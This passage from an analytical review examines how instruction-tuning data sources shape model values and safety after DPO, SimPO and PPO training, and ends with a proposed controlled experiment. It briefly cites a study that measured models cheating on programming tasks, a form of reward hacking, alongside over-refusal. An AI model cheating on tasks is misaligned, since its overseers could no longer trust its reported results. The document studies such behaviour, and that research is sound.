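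They then trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report that this hardly changed the values set by instruction tuning, and suggest that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take similar positions. But their results for the WildChat-tuned Llama model include sizeable shifts. On climate action, for example, training on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use a reference model, raised the share of supportive responses by 27 points.

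Bhatia and colleagues wanted to give the models a stronger signal, so they had Qwen2.5-72B write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the data, one with the supportive response always marked as preferred and the other with the opposing response. The appendix gives results for both instruction sources, so readers can estimate how much of the difference between them remained after preference training.

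After instruction tuning, the WildChat Llama model's neutral share on immigration was 37 points higher than the Alpaca Llama model's (38 − 1). DPO with opposing responses preferred then lowered the WildChat model's share by 40 points and the Alpaca model's by 8, which reduced the gap to 5 points (37 − 40 + 8). The other gaps are calculated the same way.

| Later training | Gap with support preferred | Gap with opposition preferred |
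|---|---:|---:|
| None | 37 | 37 |
| DPO | 1 | 5 |
| SimPO | 21 | 30 |
| PPO | 46 | 33 |

DPO nearly erased the difference in neutral share, SimPO reduced it, and PPO kept or enlarged it. But when opposition was preferred, PPO raised the opposing share by 5 points for the WildChat-tuned model and by 36 points for the Alpaca-tuned one, averaged over all 11 topics. Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that PPO largely preserves the values set by instruction tuning holds only for the models tuned on WildChat.

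The figures used in the immigration calculation may be wrong. The appendix prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models tuned on Alpaca, probably because of a copying error. If the figures belong to Qwen, the gaps in the table are meaningless. The contrast under PPO would remain, since the WildChat-tuned Qwen model's opposing share rose by only about 1 point. The two sources also differ in size, with 256,000 training examples from WildChat and 47,000 from Alpaca, so the amount of training may explain why one model changed more.

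Evidence from commercial models also suggests that instruction tuning can have lasting effects. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only instruction tuning after pretraining. The versions behaved very similarly on tests of unsafe responses, over-refusal and cheating on programming tasks. The paper cautions that this may not apply to other model families, and the safety scores of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 did change in later stages. The study also used only Gemini's own instruction mixture, so it doesn't show how much a different source would have changed the models' behaviour. A follow-up by the same team, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from the instruction data often fails to remove the behaviour.

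### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies applies the same preference training and reinforcement learning to models tuned on different instruction sources and then compares their chat quality, benchmark scores and safety. A direct test would tune one base model separately on FLAN V2, OpenAssistant, Alpaca and WildChat, using the same number of response tokens from each. Every model would then get the same preference pairs and the same reinforcement learning problems. Three random seeds per source would give 12 runs at each of the three stages. The experimenters would measure length-controlled win rates, fixed-answer benchmark scores, compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal after every stage.

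A second version should let each model write its own candidate responses for preference training, as in Tülu 3. If models trained on different sources differ more at the end of this version than at the end of the first, the sources probably also shaped the preference data. Repeating both versions with the same author's responses to all four sets of instructions would separate the lasting effect of the instructions from the effect of who wrote the responses.

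The two sources need to produce models with very different scores at the start, because $\rho$ is unreliable when the first gap is small. If two models start 2 points apart and each gap has a standard error of 2 points, the experiment can't show whether later training erased the difference or doubled it. Models trained on sources such as FLAN V2 and WildChat should differ by much more than that in chat, but experimenters would probably need more seeds to compare benchmark averages.
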